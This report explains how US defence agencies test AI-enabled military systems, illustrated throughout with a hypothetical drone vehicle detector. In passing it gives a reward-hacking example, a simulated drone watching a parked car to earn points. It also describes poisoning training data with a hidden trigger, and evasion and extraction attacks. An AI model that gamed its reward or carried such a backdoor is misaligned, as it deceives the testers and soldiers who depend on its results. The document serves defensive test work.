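An enemy on the ground usually cannot edit the pixels in a drone's images, but it can paint a pattern on a truck. That attack is cruder and has to work from many angles and in changing light, so a classifier that fails a test that edits pixels directly may be safer in the field than the result suggests. Overestimating a classifier's safety is more dangerous, and testers could do this if every attack in their library fails. That result shows only that those attacks fail, and an enemy with more time may find one that works.

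### Where the classifier looks

A saliency map is a coloured overlay showing which parts of a picture most affected the model's answer. The Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) makes these maps using either white-box methods, which use the model's internal calculations, or black-box methods, which need only its outputs. Black-box methods therefore also work when the contractor will not hand over the model.

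One black-box method is to cover part of a picture and run the classifier again. Suppose the classifier is 92% confident that a picture shows a tank. Its confidence drops to 85% when the turret is covered, but to 30% when a patch of sand beside the tank is covered. Repeating this across the picture produces a map of how much each area affects the classifier's confidence. In this case, the map suggests that the classifier depends on the sand. The tester can then run the classifier on pictures of tanks on grass and see whether accuracy falls.

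That second step is necessary because a saliency map shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not why. A bright patch over the turret could mean that the classifier recognises turrets, or that it responds to any dark circle. Different methods can also produce different maps for the same image, and people can easily trust a map too much when it matches their own idea of a tank. The maps are more useful for identifying possible problems to test than for showing that a model is sound.

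### Drift after the test

DataEval's shift tool looks for statistical differences between pictures from operations and the training data. It does not need labels for the new pictures, which is useful when thousands arrive each day. If a tenth of the training pictures showed snow and most of the new ones do, the tool should flag the change well before anyone has counted the classifier's mistakes.

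An alarm can occur without a loss of accuracy, for example when a new camera setting makes every picture slightly brighter. DataEval therefore also offers bounds on model performance under "covariate shift", a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for any given input the same. This resembles the earlier calculation of recall for different shares of snow.

An inflatable decoy breaks that assumption. It looks like a tank and appears where tanks appear, so the new pictures resemble the old ones and the tool has little to detect. But the correct label has changed from "tank" to "no vehicle". Someone has to check what was actually on the ground to find the problem, so DataEval's feature list includes guidance on sampling new data to assess a model's errors.

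None of these five kinds of test has a set pass mark, so the programme has to decide whether 82% accuracy in heavy blur is good enough for its mission.

### Do programmes use the tools?

JATIC is funded from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2029, according to the Checkmaite documentation. In November 2024, Kitware announced a $2.2 million contract for a second phase of work on its two toolkits (Kitware, 2024). Several of the JATIC libraries are open source. A Department of War page lists JATIC among its current programmes, for use by military programmes, research laboratories, industry and academia.

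This evidence does not show how many weapon programmes have used the tools, or whether a result from them has ever changed a decision, and neither the CDAO nor the contractors appear to have published such figures. The survey showed that programmes wanted help, but not that they used it once it was available. The office that will house JATIC also has a new name. Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported the change on 18 November 2026. Staff losses at the CDAO are a separate problem.

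Even if the government and its contractors widely adopted the same tools, testing might not be independent. A contractor can run those tools on images it chose itself and produce a polished report. An outsider would still need to repeat the contractor's tests, though shared tools make that easier.

### Testing before there is a programme

The developmental test office's February 2025 guidebook covers more of a system's life than JATIC does. It organises the work by purpose: measuring performance, measuring risk, informing engineers and informing the managers who buy the system.

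The biggest change is that testers would gather evidence from early research through to use in the field, rather than in a series of separate test events, and would use each result to shape the next test. The office calls this approach "developmental test and evaluation as a continuum". In the Department of Defense guidebook, this often means testers join experiments and prototype work before a formal acquisition programme exists. The chart that pairs decisions with the measurements they require would also start that early.

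For the Army drone, involving testers early could save a year. If a tester checks the training data in October and finds no images of snow, a team can photograph vehicles in snow that winter. Finding the gap in March would mean waiting for the next winter or traveling somewhere cold.

However, testers who have advised on the training data, helped to rewrite the requirements and suggested how troops should use the drone have lost some technical independence, as the IEEE defines it, and may be slow to conclude that their own advice was bad. The arrangement is easier to defend for developmental testers, who have always worked close to the engineers, because a separate organisation runs the operational test, though it makes that later test more important.

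### Training data and synthetic data

Conventional developmental testing covers equipment and software, and the AI guidebook adds the dataset. Testers should help the programme manager find errors in the training data and gaps in its coverage of the intended missions and environments, but the programme manager remains responsible for fixing them. The guidebook left fuller advice on how to verify, validate and accredit data for a later edition, while the department developed its policies. This omission is unfortunate because data is one of the few parts of a learned component that an independent analyst can examine directly.

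Synthetic data are images or other inputs generated by a computer. They can show rare or dangerous situations at little cost, and the guidebook notes that one model can generate test data for another. It also recommends software that automates the search for rare failures. All the tools it describes for this purpose assume an accredited simulation, meaning one that an official has accepted as good enough for a particular use. Without one, the search may find thousands of failures that could happen only in the simulator and miss real-world failures.

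The second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), relies even more heavily on simulation. It covers machines that act physically without continuous human control, such as an undersea vehicle that chooses its own route. Testers cannot send such a vehicle through every sea state and every encounter with another ship. The recommended methods include varying simulated conditions automatically, trying the software on a substitute vehicle, and combining real equipment with simulated forces. The first data problems the guidebook lists are realism and availability.

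Synthetic data create another risk if the developer and the tester use the same image generator. For example, the generator may give every truck unnaturally clean edges. A detector that has learned to look for those edges will score well on both the training and the test images but fail on muddy trucks. Testers can guard against this by including real images that were not used in training.

### What testers can see of the model

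The office recommends two kinds of document to make models traceable. A model card describes the type of model, its intended uses and its known weaknesses. A data card describes where the training data came from and how the developers processed them. Testers can use both to decide where to look for problems. But the development team writes the cards, so they are not independent assessments and will not include weaknesses the developers missed.

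The Department of Defense guidebook says that explainable AI methods, which include saliency maps, can "sometimes" give insight into when and why a system fails. They may help with reward hacking, in which a model that learns by trial and error finds a way to score well without doing the intended job. For example, a simulated drone that earns points for every minute it keeps a vehicle in view might learn to watch a parked car all day. A tester would spot this at once by watching the drone's behaviour, but would miss it by looking only at the high score.

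For autonomous systems, the September guidebook adds "cognitive instrumentation", which roughly means recording what the software perceives and decides while it operates. If an autonomous truck stops for no visible reason, the recording might show that it mistook a shadow for a ditch. Programmes need to plan for this early, because recording points are hard to add to a finished system.

Both guidebooks also cover runtime assurance, which avoids much of the visibility problem. A simple monitor watches the learned component and switches to a safe backup if the system is about to break a limit, such as leaving its permitted area. Because the monitor can be ordinary hand-written code, analysts can trace its requirements line by line, as in traditional IV&V. This is probably the best way to keep using the old methods unchanged, but it works only for limits that a programmer can write down. A programmer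 can easily write a rule to stay below 500 metres, but a rule against mistaking an ambulance for a tank would require the monitor to recognise ambulances, which brings back the visibility problem.

### The concept of employment

A concept of employment sets out how troops will use a system, for which tasks and under what limits. Testers have traditionally evaluated systems against a fixed concept, but the AI guidebook recommends using test results to help revise it. If the drone's detector works well within one kilometre by day but badly at night, the Army could improve the detector or tell units to use it only by day and within that range.

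The second option, restricting how the system is used, is cheap and can be reasonable, since armies already restrict the use of many weapons. But if a programme office may narrow the system's purpose after each bad result, the system will eventually pass validation. Units in combat may also ignore the restrictions, especially if they have only one drone. Testers should therefore record which restrictions came from the mission and which were added because the model failed.

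The Department of Defense guidebook warns that requirements and concepts of operation for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. Among other methods, it suggests certifying a system for particular tasks, much as a soldier qualifies on one vehicle at a time. The guidebook also points out that autonomy moves some responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. With a driverless vehicle, for example, reviewing the test report may be the last time a person considers whether it will stop for a pedestrian.

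### How far do the two offices agree?

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the developmental test office give largely the same advice. The CDAO calls for teams to "shift left", meaning start testing earlier, and "shift right", meaning continue testing after deployment. Together, these amount to what the developmental test office calls a continuum. Both offices advise teams to test the people and the AI together, and warn about opaque models and reward hacking.

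The guidance documents overlap a good deal, and some of the overlap is deliberate. The AI guidebook covers the CDAO's four frameworks in about nine pages and adds its own recommendations on human systems integration. The autonomy guidebook has further sections on AI model metrics, adversarial testing, formal methods and human-machine teaming. It also covers assurance cases, a subject for which the CDAO had planned a framework in 2022.

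A tester on the Army drone would have to work out which documents apply. The AI guidebook covers the detector on its own, because the autonomy guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act. If the drone also flies itself around obstacles, the autonomy guidebook covers that part, even if the flight software uses only hand-written rules. A combined guidebook would be easier to use, and the office has said it will consider one.

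The CDAO provides software and help for beginners, and its frameworks also cover operational testing. The developmental test office provides more guidance on contracts, requirements and certification, which a programme has to settle before it has a model to test with the CDAO's tools.

### What is advice and what is an obligation?

Nearly all of this is advice. The autonomy guidebook states that it "is not a directive", and the AI guidebook describes itself as guidance for government test teams. No programme has to follow the CDAO's frameworks or use JATIC.

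The CDAO's 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit is meant to help project teams put the department's ethical principles for AI into practice. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) classes it as supplemental guidance, along with the CDAO's test documents. The developmental test office turns some of the same principles into tasks for testers. For example, because a system should be "governable", the test strategy should include ways to detect unwanted behaviour and to check that people can switch the system off. Accountability for how commanders use a system is outside the testers' job.

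Autonomous weapons are subject to firmer rules. DoD Directive 3000.09 requires a review before formal development. A panel must verify, among other things, that the design allows commanders to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and that the test plans are adequate given the possible consequences of a mistake. Another review before fielding checks that the testing was adequate and complete, and that engineers can reprogramme the system quickly enough to correct errors. The Army drone would probably not need these reviews, because a soldier decides on each launch. The 2024 manual sets separate binding requirements for operational tests of AI-enabled systems.

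Lugo and Davis examined what this mixture means for a programme office. They invented two programmes, one for AI targeting and one for conventional flight planning, took both through the planning phase of the department's software acquisition pathway, and judged at each step whether the official documents gave explicit, partial or no support. The pathway handled modular development and general cybersecurity consistently. Support was weaker or absent for managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain and dealing with drift. For example, the rules covered data protection and ownership rights but set no programme-level requirements for label quality or for records of where the data came from.

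The supplemental documents filled some of these gaps. But according to Lugo and Davis, AI-specific controls are scattered across them and missing from the plans and reviews that a programme must complete, so each office interprets the advice for itself. Their evidence is two researchers' reading of policy for hypothetical programmes, and a capable programme office might do much better than the documents require. For example, its contract could require the contractor to provide data cards, label checks and access for government testers.

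## What must an operational test of an AI-enabled system include?

Operational testing of AI is subject to both binding rules and advice. The main rules are in Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.101, which the operational test director's office issued on 9 December 2024. The manual applies throughout the department and to every acquisition route, although the director can approve exceptions for programmes on the oversight list. It covers data and planning in detail and lists many qualities to evaluate, but it sets no minimum score for any of them.

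### Which systems does the manual cover?

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, because the test procedures for this kind of AI are the most mature. The Army drone's vehicle detector is a typical example. The manual also applies to missile defence and highly classified programmes.

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), generative AI (which produces text, images or code) or "other advanced types of AI". The director's office intends to add them when the test procedures mature. It has not defined "advanced", which gives a programme office some room to argue that its model is exempt. A system built around an excluded model is exempt only from the procedures written for AI, and still needs an operational test under the Department of Defense's general instruction.

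The manual's exclusion of generative AI seems inconsistent with a later passage, which requires test plans to account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits. The examples include data poisoning and hallucinations. The manual defines a hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, which is a fault of generative models. This may be a drafting mistake, but the passage makes sense for a system that combines several kinds of model. If a language model at the ground station turned the drone's detections into a written report, it could add a truck the drone had not detected. The manual has no procedure for testing the language model, but a test plan for the whole system would have to account for such false reports.

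### Testing the model alone is optional

Under the Department of Defense manual, testers "must" evaluate the model inside the complete system, including how it interacts with other components and with the people who use it. They "may" also test the model on its own.

The wording is somewhat ambiguous because "AI model" testing is on the list of what testing must include, but every activity under that heading is optional. The test strategy must also include model metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. A test team therefore has to consider how well the model performs, but it can use measurements from the contractor or developmental testers.

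The whole system should come first because a test on single photographs cannot show how often the drone will find its target. Suppose the detector finds a truck in 60% of individual video frames. If its mistakes in different frames were independent, it would miss the truck in three frames in a row 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so the drone would find it about 94% of the time. But if the truck is under a tree, the detector will probably miss it in all three. The drone's true success rate over three frames is somewhere between 60% and 94%.

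However, a team that skips the standalone test and relies on flights alone will see few of the rare conditions in which the detector might fail. Testers can run thousands of stored images through a detector in an afternoon, while a field test may include only a few dozen flights.

Matching the model's capabilities to the system's requirements is also optional, even though it is the manual's closest equivalent to the tracing that IV&V analysts do with ordinary code. The manual requires testers to verify the model's behaviour, but they do so by running it through operational test cases. Verification and validation of a learned component are therefore hard to tell apart, since both depend mainly on watching what the system does.

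### Planning

The test strategy must start by assessing the risks to the mission. If a drone is identifying trucks, missing a truck and labeling an ambulance as a truck each count as one error in an accuracy score. The second error is much worse, so a risk-based test plan would include far more ambulances than the drone would encounter on an ordinary flight.

The strategy must consider each model in the system and their combined results. The drone might carry a separate classifier that identifies the type of each vehicle the detector finds. The contractor may have tested it on neat photographs with the vehicle in the centre. In flight, the classifier receives whatever the detector cuts out of the video, which may show only half a truck.

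The strategy must include a model card and a data card, the developer's summaries of a model and its training data, although another paragraph of the Department of Defense manual requires the programme manager to prepare such documents only "as necessary". The drone's data card might record that the contractor labelled 40,000 photographs, all taken at two American ranges between April and October. The model card might report 86% recall within one kilometre and 61% at three kilometres. An operational tester who read both would notice that none of the training photographs were taken in winter, and would put snow near the top of the list of test conditions.

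The plan for a particular test must be more exact, stating how and how often the developer trains each model, whether any training happens during the test, and what retesting follows. If the contractor updated the detector halfway through 40 flights, only 20 flights would have tested the version the Army meant to buy. The plan must also distinguish real data from synthetic data and explain how the test data differ from the training data. The manual has separate rules on access to the contractor's model and on an independent test dataset, which testers withhold from the developer.

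### Preparation and execution

Before the test, the test organisations hold the same kind of readiness review as for any other system. The manual adds only that they must identify when to repeat the review, based on the risk assessment or a major change to the programme. If the contractor retrains the model every month, they could have to repeat it often.

Testers must automate as much of the test as possible. The manual gives several software-testing methods as examples. In fuzz testing, a program feeds the system random or corrupted inputs, such as torn video frames or an altitude of minus 500 metres, and testers look for failures. In differential testing, they give the same inputs to two similar versions of the system and look for disagreements. For example, they could run 5,000 frames through the contractor's laboratory detector and the compressed one on the drone. If the two disagree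 on 300 frames, testers can start by labelling those 300 instead of all 5,000, although this will not reveal mistakes that both versions make.

Testers must also collect data on how the system perceives its surroundings, processes the information and carries out its task. For the drone, they would save the camera image, the detector's output, the picture on the soldier's screen and the soldier's response. If the soldier misses a truck, the testers can then see whether the detector missed it too, or marked it only after the truck had gone.

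Simulations can cover conditions that are too rare or dangerous to stage, if the test organisation can show that they represent the system and its surroundings accurately enough. The Department of Defense manual encourages testers to use simulations to explore how a system fails when it is damaged or degraded.

The hardest requirement at this stage is to explain how the system performs across the full range of operating conditions, including conditions between the ones tested. The manual suggests some measures of how well the data represent real operations, but the testers themselves have to argue that the data are representative.

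### Beyond accuracy

The department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the manual makes them part of the evaluation of a system's effectiveness and suitability. The definitions are broad, so the questions for the drone here are only examples of what a tester might ask:

| Principle | Meaning in the manual or directive | Possible question for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgement and care | How often do soldiers study the video before approving a launch? |
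| Equitable | The AI is fair, with little unintended bias | Does the detector mark some kinds of civilian vehicle as military far more than others? |
| Traceable | Staff understand the AI and can audit its methods and data | Can staff find out which version of the model produced a particular detection? |
| Reliable | The AI has defined uses and works consistently within them | Does recall hold up at every distance the Army has approved? |
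| Governable | The AI can detect unintended consequences, and people can switch it off | Can a soldier turn off the detector in flight and still control the drone? |

For specifics, the manual refers testers to the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit. Some of the principles are much easier to test than others. Testers can easily time how long it takes to switch off a detector. Judgement is harder to test, because soldiers who use good judgement on a test range may behave differently when they are exhausted and under fire.

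The evaluation must also cover system safety, security and interpretability, which is how well people can understand the model's decisions. The Department of Defense manual goes further and requires testers to assess whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was designed for. One way to measure this would be to pause the video before the detector's output appears and ask the soldier whether the detector will mark the vehicle. If soldiers are right 85% of the time in clear weather but 55% in haze, they have little idea when the detector is likely to fail.

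Testers must also find out whether users notice and respond to unexpected behaviour. For the drone, they could secretly delay the detector's boxes by two seconds and record how long the crew takes to realise something is wrong.

Another item on the list is "confidence between the user and the DoD system". Users can also be too confident in a system. In the earlier example, 80 of the detector's 120 flags were correct. If soldiers accepted 95% of the flags, whether correct or not, they would accept 38 of the 40 false ones. A questionnaire would show only that these soldiers trust the detector, so testers should compare that trust with how often the detector is right.

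The manual's measure of workload is how much work the system can handle, not the strain on the operator. Elsewhere, the manual does call for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators, so a drone crew might wear heart-rate monitors during a long flight with many false alarms.

Emergent behaviour is unexpected behaviour that comes from the interaction of simpler parts. Suppose the drone's camera turns towards the detection with the highest confidence. Once the detector finds one clearly visible truck, the camera may stay on it and stop searching for others. The detector and the camera control would each pass a separate test, yet the drone would miss most of a convoy. Testers must describe such behaviour and any changes that occur because the system keeps learning from the data it receives.

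### Attacks on the model

Live fire testing of AI must include attacks on the AI itself. The Department of Defense manual lists data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction as counter-AI techniques.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a developer uses to build or test a model. For example, an attacker could add a few hundred photographs of trucks with a yellow triangle on the roof, all labelled "no vehicle", to the training data. A detector trained on them might miss any truck with a yellow triangle. It would still score well in an ordinary test, because none of the test photographs would contain the triangle. Testers could check the programme's defences by poisoning a copy of the training data and seeing whether the developer's inspections detect the change.

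Evasion means fooling a trained model, for example with nets, decoys or the painted patterns mentioned earlier. A field test against a mock enemy is a good way to test for evasion if the mock enemy includes people who know how detectors fail.

Interrogation means querying a model to obtain information from it. An enemy who captured a working drone could show it thousands of pictures and learn which camouflage works best. The manual's definition of extraction is vague enough to describe ordinary data analysis. In computer security, the term usually means copying a model or recovering its training data. An enemy with a good copy of the detector could take as long as needed to calculate attacks on the original, like the changes to individual pixels in the earlier example.

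The manual requires tests of these attacks but does not specify how to run them or how skilled the attackers should be. A programme could meet the requirement with a weak attempt at each attack, so the quality of the tests depends heavily on who designs them.

### The final evaluation

The manual has one sentence on analysis and one on reporting, and both refer testers to the department's general rules. The report states whether the drone as a whole is effective, suitable and survivable, and, where relevant, whether its weapon is lethal enough. It does not include a separate verdict on the AI.

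An inaccurate detector therefore does not automatically fail. If crews with the drone find enemy vehicles faster than crews without it, and make no more serious mistakes, testers could reasonably call the system effective despite its low recall. Testers must also evaluate the consequences of possible errors, so they should not overlook a few errors that could kill civilians just because average performance is good.

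### Monitoring after fielding

The programme manager must plan for testing after the system enters service, including the criteria that would trigger another operational test. The test strategy must contain a monitoring plan and list the measurements to repeat as sensors, data and threats change. Test organisations must support this monitoring and enable timely detection of data drift. The Department of Defense manual sets no schedule and does not define "timely".

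Soldiers' responses to the drone's detections help testers estimate precision more than recall, because soldiers can reject a false alarm but may never know about a truck that the detector missed. To estimate recall, someone has to search some of the video in which the detector marked nothing. Suppose the detector correctly marks 300 trucks in a month, and analysts find five different trucks in a random 5% of the unmarked video. That suggests the detector missed about 100 trucks, which gives a recall of 300 out of 400, or 75%. The estimate is rough because it is based on only five trucks, but it is much better than no estimate.

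The manual gives automatic alerts, automatic shutdown and a return to an earlier version as examples of what to do when performance falls. Returning to an earlier version works well if a bad update caused the problem, but is less helpful if the operating conditions have changed. For example, if a detector's performance falls when the first snow arrives, last summer's version will probably be no better, and it may be safer to turn the detector off and have soldiers watch the video themselves.

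A contractor could also change a model without telling the military, which would undermine both the original test and the monitoring. In June 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to prevent this through contracts or other means. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers any material change to an AI system that troops depend on.

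### Further duties for armed systems

The testing rules in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, cover both semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as the Army drone, engages only targets that an operator has selected. The drone therefore doesn't need the directive's senior reviews, but it must still meet the testing requirements, which apply to every acquisition route, whether or not a programme is on the oversight list.

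The directive applies regardless of how the developer trained the AI. An armed drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning would be outside the 2024 manual's AI procedures but would still have to meet the directive's testing requirements. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, cyber weapons or mines, among other systems.

Testing must show that a weapon works as expected against an adapting enemy and stays within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop the engagement or ask the operator for further input. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour and check that the AI is robust. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still completing the mission.

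Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms with new data, though the Department of Defense directive sets no deadline. For the drone, testers could give the contractor 2,000 photographs of vehicles in snow and time how long it takes to retrain, retest and install the detector.

After initial operational testing, any further change requires enough testing to show that critical safety features still work. The directive emphasizes changes to a weapon's operating states and the transitions between them. The drone might have four states: searching, tracking, waiting for approval and attacking. Engineers can list the permitted transitions in a four-by-four table called a state transition matrix. Normally the drone can attack only after waiting for approval. An update that let it go straight from tracking to attacking would change only one entry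 in the table, but it would let the drone attack without a soldier's approval. Such a change may require a new operational test of the whole system.

It would also make the drone an autonomous weapon, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The same could be true if a soldier ordered the drone to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, because the directive counts a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank, as a specific target group. The drone would then need to pass both senior reviews, each by two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

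Some systems are exempt from these reviews, including supervised systems that defend crewed vehicles against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing requirements. Those requirements use fairly vague terms, such as "rigorous" and "sufficient confidence", which leave a lot to the judgment of the people who approve the test plan.

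### A test plan for the drone

Here is what part of the finished plan might look like. The numbers are invented, since the manual and the directive leave them to the planners:

| Part of the plan | Entry for the drone | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Detector version 4.2 on the drone's own computer, with no retraining during the three-week test | The plan must state when training happens |
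| Model alone | 6,000 withheld images, with recall reported by distance and weather | Metrics are required, but a standalone test is optional |
| Missions | 48 flights by eight crews against a mock enemy with nets, decoys and ambulances | Yes |
| Users | Crews predict the detector's output on 200 paused clips, and testers introduce a fault on six flights | The evaluation is required, but the method is open |
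| Attacks | A specialist team attempts poisoning and extraction in a laboratory, and evasion in the field | Yes |
| Simulation | 2,000 virtual flights in heavy snow and with a damaged camera, checked against real flights | Yes, to support testing of rare and dangerous conditions |
| Reprogramming | The contractor retrains the detector on new snow images while testers time the process | Yes, under Directive 3000.09 |
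| After fielding | Analysts check unmarked video every month, and estimated recall below 70% triggers a new test | A monitoring plan and triggers are required, but the threshold is open |

The flights and the monthly search through video are the expensive parts of this plan. They are also the easiest for a programme office to reduce, because neither document sets a minimum number of flights or searches. For a programme on the oversight list, the operational test director can refuse to approve a plan with too few flights.

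### Have the rules changed since?

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and called for a review every year after that. In March, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* had dated the latest version to January 2023, and in late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. No new version appears to have been published by early December 2026, although the department could have finished one without releasing it.

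One dispute about the update could change which systems need these tests. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, that people still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon mainly to drones and missiles. They want the definition to explicitly cover software that commands those weapons, if the software can select and engage targets without a human operator. They acknowledge that the existing definition already depends on what a system does, so the new wording might mostly prevent arguments about whether software counts as a weapon. That would still help testers, because a drone that follows orders perfectly can hit the wrong target if the software commanding it makes a mistake, and testing the drone alone would not reveal that mistake.

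The 2024 manual also appears to be unchanged, and its public version still does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning. A revision may follow, because the memorandum requires the department to align its related guidance with the new policy. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. Officials were to send these methods to the White House for review before any publication, and parts may be classified.

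## How do testers get access to a model and keep their test data from its developer?

The test plan for the Army drone called for 6,000 images that the contractor had never seen and for laboratory attacks on the contractor's detector. Testers therefore have to keep some data from the contractor while persuading it to share much of its own. Both jobs start early. In slides from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, Pomales (2025) lists protecting and reserving key data among the tasks for the development phase.

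### The four datasets

Developers normally divide their data into training, validation and test sets. The Department of Defense manual adds a fourth, the independent test dataset:

| Dataset | Who has it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer, with access for testers | Teaching the model, but never judging its operational performance |
| Validation | Developer, with access for testers | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning it |
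| Test | Developer and testers | Measuring what the trained model can and cannot do |
| Independent test | Testers and their trusted agent | Judging operational performance on data the developer has not seen |

Sharing the third set lets the contractor and the government compare results on the same images. If the contractor reports 86% recall and the government gets 79% with the same model, the images aren't the cause of the gap. The two teams can then check for differences in their software or in how they count detections. But the contractor could have tuned the model to the shared images, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well the model would perform in combat.

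The independent set must have no "common instance" with the other three. This rule still allows near-duplicates, such as successive video frames, so testers would do better to reserve whole flights or locations for the independent set. They also need access to the contractor's data to check for overlap.

One paragraph of the manual says that developers and testers will share the "test datasets", and another requires testers to withhold "the test datasets". The second paragraph must mean the independent set, but a contract that copied this ambiguous wording could lead to a dispute over which images the contractor may see.

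The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing describes a cheaper method. Developers typically set aside 10 to 30% of their data for testing, and they can divide it between their own test set and one or more independent sets for outside testers. The guidebook recommends that testers help split the data. However, the drone contractor has no winter photographs, so a split would give the testers no images of snow, and the contractor's staff would already have handled every image.

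### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

The independent set must include conditions like those in the training data as well as new ones, and it must allow for faulty inputs, such as a frozen video frame. The manual bases the set on existing scenarios, for example those the department uses for defence planning. This makes it harder for anyone to pick conditions that suit the result they want.

It may seem wasteful to withhold familiar images when the unfamiliar ones are the harder test. Suppose two detectors each score 89% recall on the shared test set, and testers then try them on withheld images:

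| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on shared test set | 89% | 89% |
| Recall on withheld images, familiar conditions | 88% | 70% |
| Recall on withheld images, snow and camouflage nets | 55% | 54% |

Detector A has learned to find vehicles in the conditions it trained on, and its developer probably needs more varied training data. Detector B does much worse even in familiar conditions, so its developer may have tuned it too closely to the shared images. If the testers had withheld only images of snow and nets, the two detectors would have looked the same.

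The Department of Defense guidebook warns that test data too similar to the training data reveal little about how a model handles new conditions, while data that are too different may make it fail without testers learning much. Researchers are still working on ways to measure similarity. One measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, is the share of combinations of conditions in one dataset that do not occur in another. If the test images contain 12 pairings of terrain and weather, and three of these never occur in the training images, the measure is 3/12, or 25%.

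### Who guards the withheld data?

The programme manager must establish a "trusted agent" together with the operational and live fire test organisations. The agent helps build and maintain the test data. The test organisations must work with the agent to choose data for their tests and hold that data in reserve.

The Department of Defense manual does not define a trusted agent or specify who may be one. Someone has to compare the contractor's images with the withheld ones, check the labels and record who has had access. A government laboratory or a research organisation with no stake in the drone could do this.

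The programme manager helps to choose the agent but also wants the drone to pass, which weakens the arrangement. If the programme also pays the agent, the agent is not financially independent in the IEEE sense. The test organisations' role in the appointment gives some protection, but a rule barring the agent from working for the contractor or reporting to the programme manager would give more.

Someone must also accredit the data, which means deciding whether they are good enough for their purpose. The developmental test office expects testers to "insist on" being the accreditation authority for independent test data. Department policy leaves that decision to the services and other components, so testers may not be given that authority.

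### What should the contract give testers?

The manual makes the programme manager responsible for giving testers the training data, the information describing them, and the model's technical specifications. But a contractor's obligations depend on its contract, so testers are supposed to help the programme manager write the terms.

Testers should seek the training and validation data, the model's architecture (how its layers of calculation fit together) and its trained parameters. They should also seek its hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how much the model adjusts after each error. With the architecture and parameters, testers could run the drone's detector on their own computers and calculate attacks on it. If they also had the training data and hyperparameters, they could repeat the training and see whether they got a similar model. The Department of Defense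 manual calls for enough detail to evaluate the developer's performance results.

Testers should also have access to the contractor's computing environment and the network where the contractor tracks versions. If the contractor reports 86% recall, the records might show whether that result came from its only model or the best of 30. But testers should not run the withheld images in that environment, because the contractor could keep copies.

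The remaining, more conventional items include evidence that the system, its software and its hardware are safe and dependable, documents that define how its components connect, and software emulations (programs that imitate equipment). Testers could use these documents and emulations to feed simulated camera images to the detector without flying the drone.

The Department of Defense guidebook also calls for a record of how the model performed throughout its development. For example, if the detector's recall in haze rose or fell by ten points each time the contractor retrained it, testers would know to recheck its performance in haze after every update.

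### Why buy the rights early?

Data rights determine what the government may do with a contractor's technical data and software. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, the presumption is that the government will generally not pay for data. According to the guidebook, most of the standard contract language predates the recent growth of machine learning. As a result, "data" may not cover training, validation and test data, and "software" may not cover the trained model. A programme office could pay for rights to the drone's data and software and still have no right to its detector's parameters.

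Contracts outside those rules generally leave more room to negotiate. In either case, the government has the most bargaining power while several companies are competing. After the award, the winner can charge a high price for anything the contract left out. It may also have discarded old versions and training records by then, since it has little reason to keep them unless asked.

The developmental test office suggests inviting bids with different levels of access. Suppose a company offers the drone for $50 million with full access to the model and its data, or for $46 million without. If testers estimate that they would need 60 more flights without access, at $100,000 each, the cheaper bid would cost $52 million in total. A programme manager is more likely to pay for access after seeing a figure like this than after hearing that access is good practice.

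Companies can reasonably object to handing over their training data or their method of generating synthetic images, which may be worth more to them than the contract. Demanding everything could drive away the company with the best detector. A right to inspect the data for testing only, on the contractor's premises if necessary, would cost less and meet many of the testers' needs.

Programme offices have had little official help with these choices. The Department of Defense guidebook cites a GAO report that found the department had issued no AI-specific guidance for buying major systems with embedded AI. The guidebook explains what to ask for but does not provide contract clauses.

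### What can testers learn from a closed model?

*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many test methods from AI research are inadequate for Pentagon programmes, because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. Researchers who devise these methods can usually inspect the data and the model, but the government may not have the right to inspect either.

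If testers can feed images to the model and see its answers, they can still measure its precision and recall on their own data. They can also use metamorphic testing, which checks how the answer changes when the input changes in a known way. For example, a mirror image of a truck should still count as a truck. Testers don't need to know the correct answer for the original image, so they can run this check on thousands of unlabelled photographs. However, a detector that gives the same wrong answer for both images will pass.

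Another black-box method, called LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of one image, records the model's confidence on each and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Like a saliency map, the formula shows which parts of the image mattered most. The formula holds only for that image and slightly altered versions of it. LIME works best when the model provides a numerical score.

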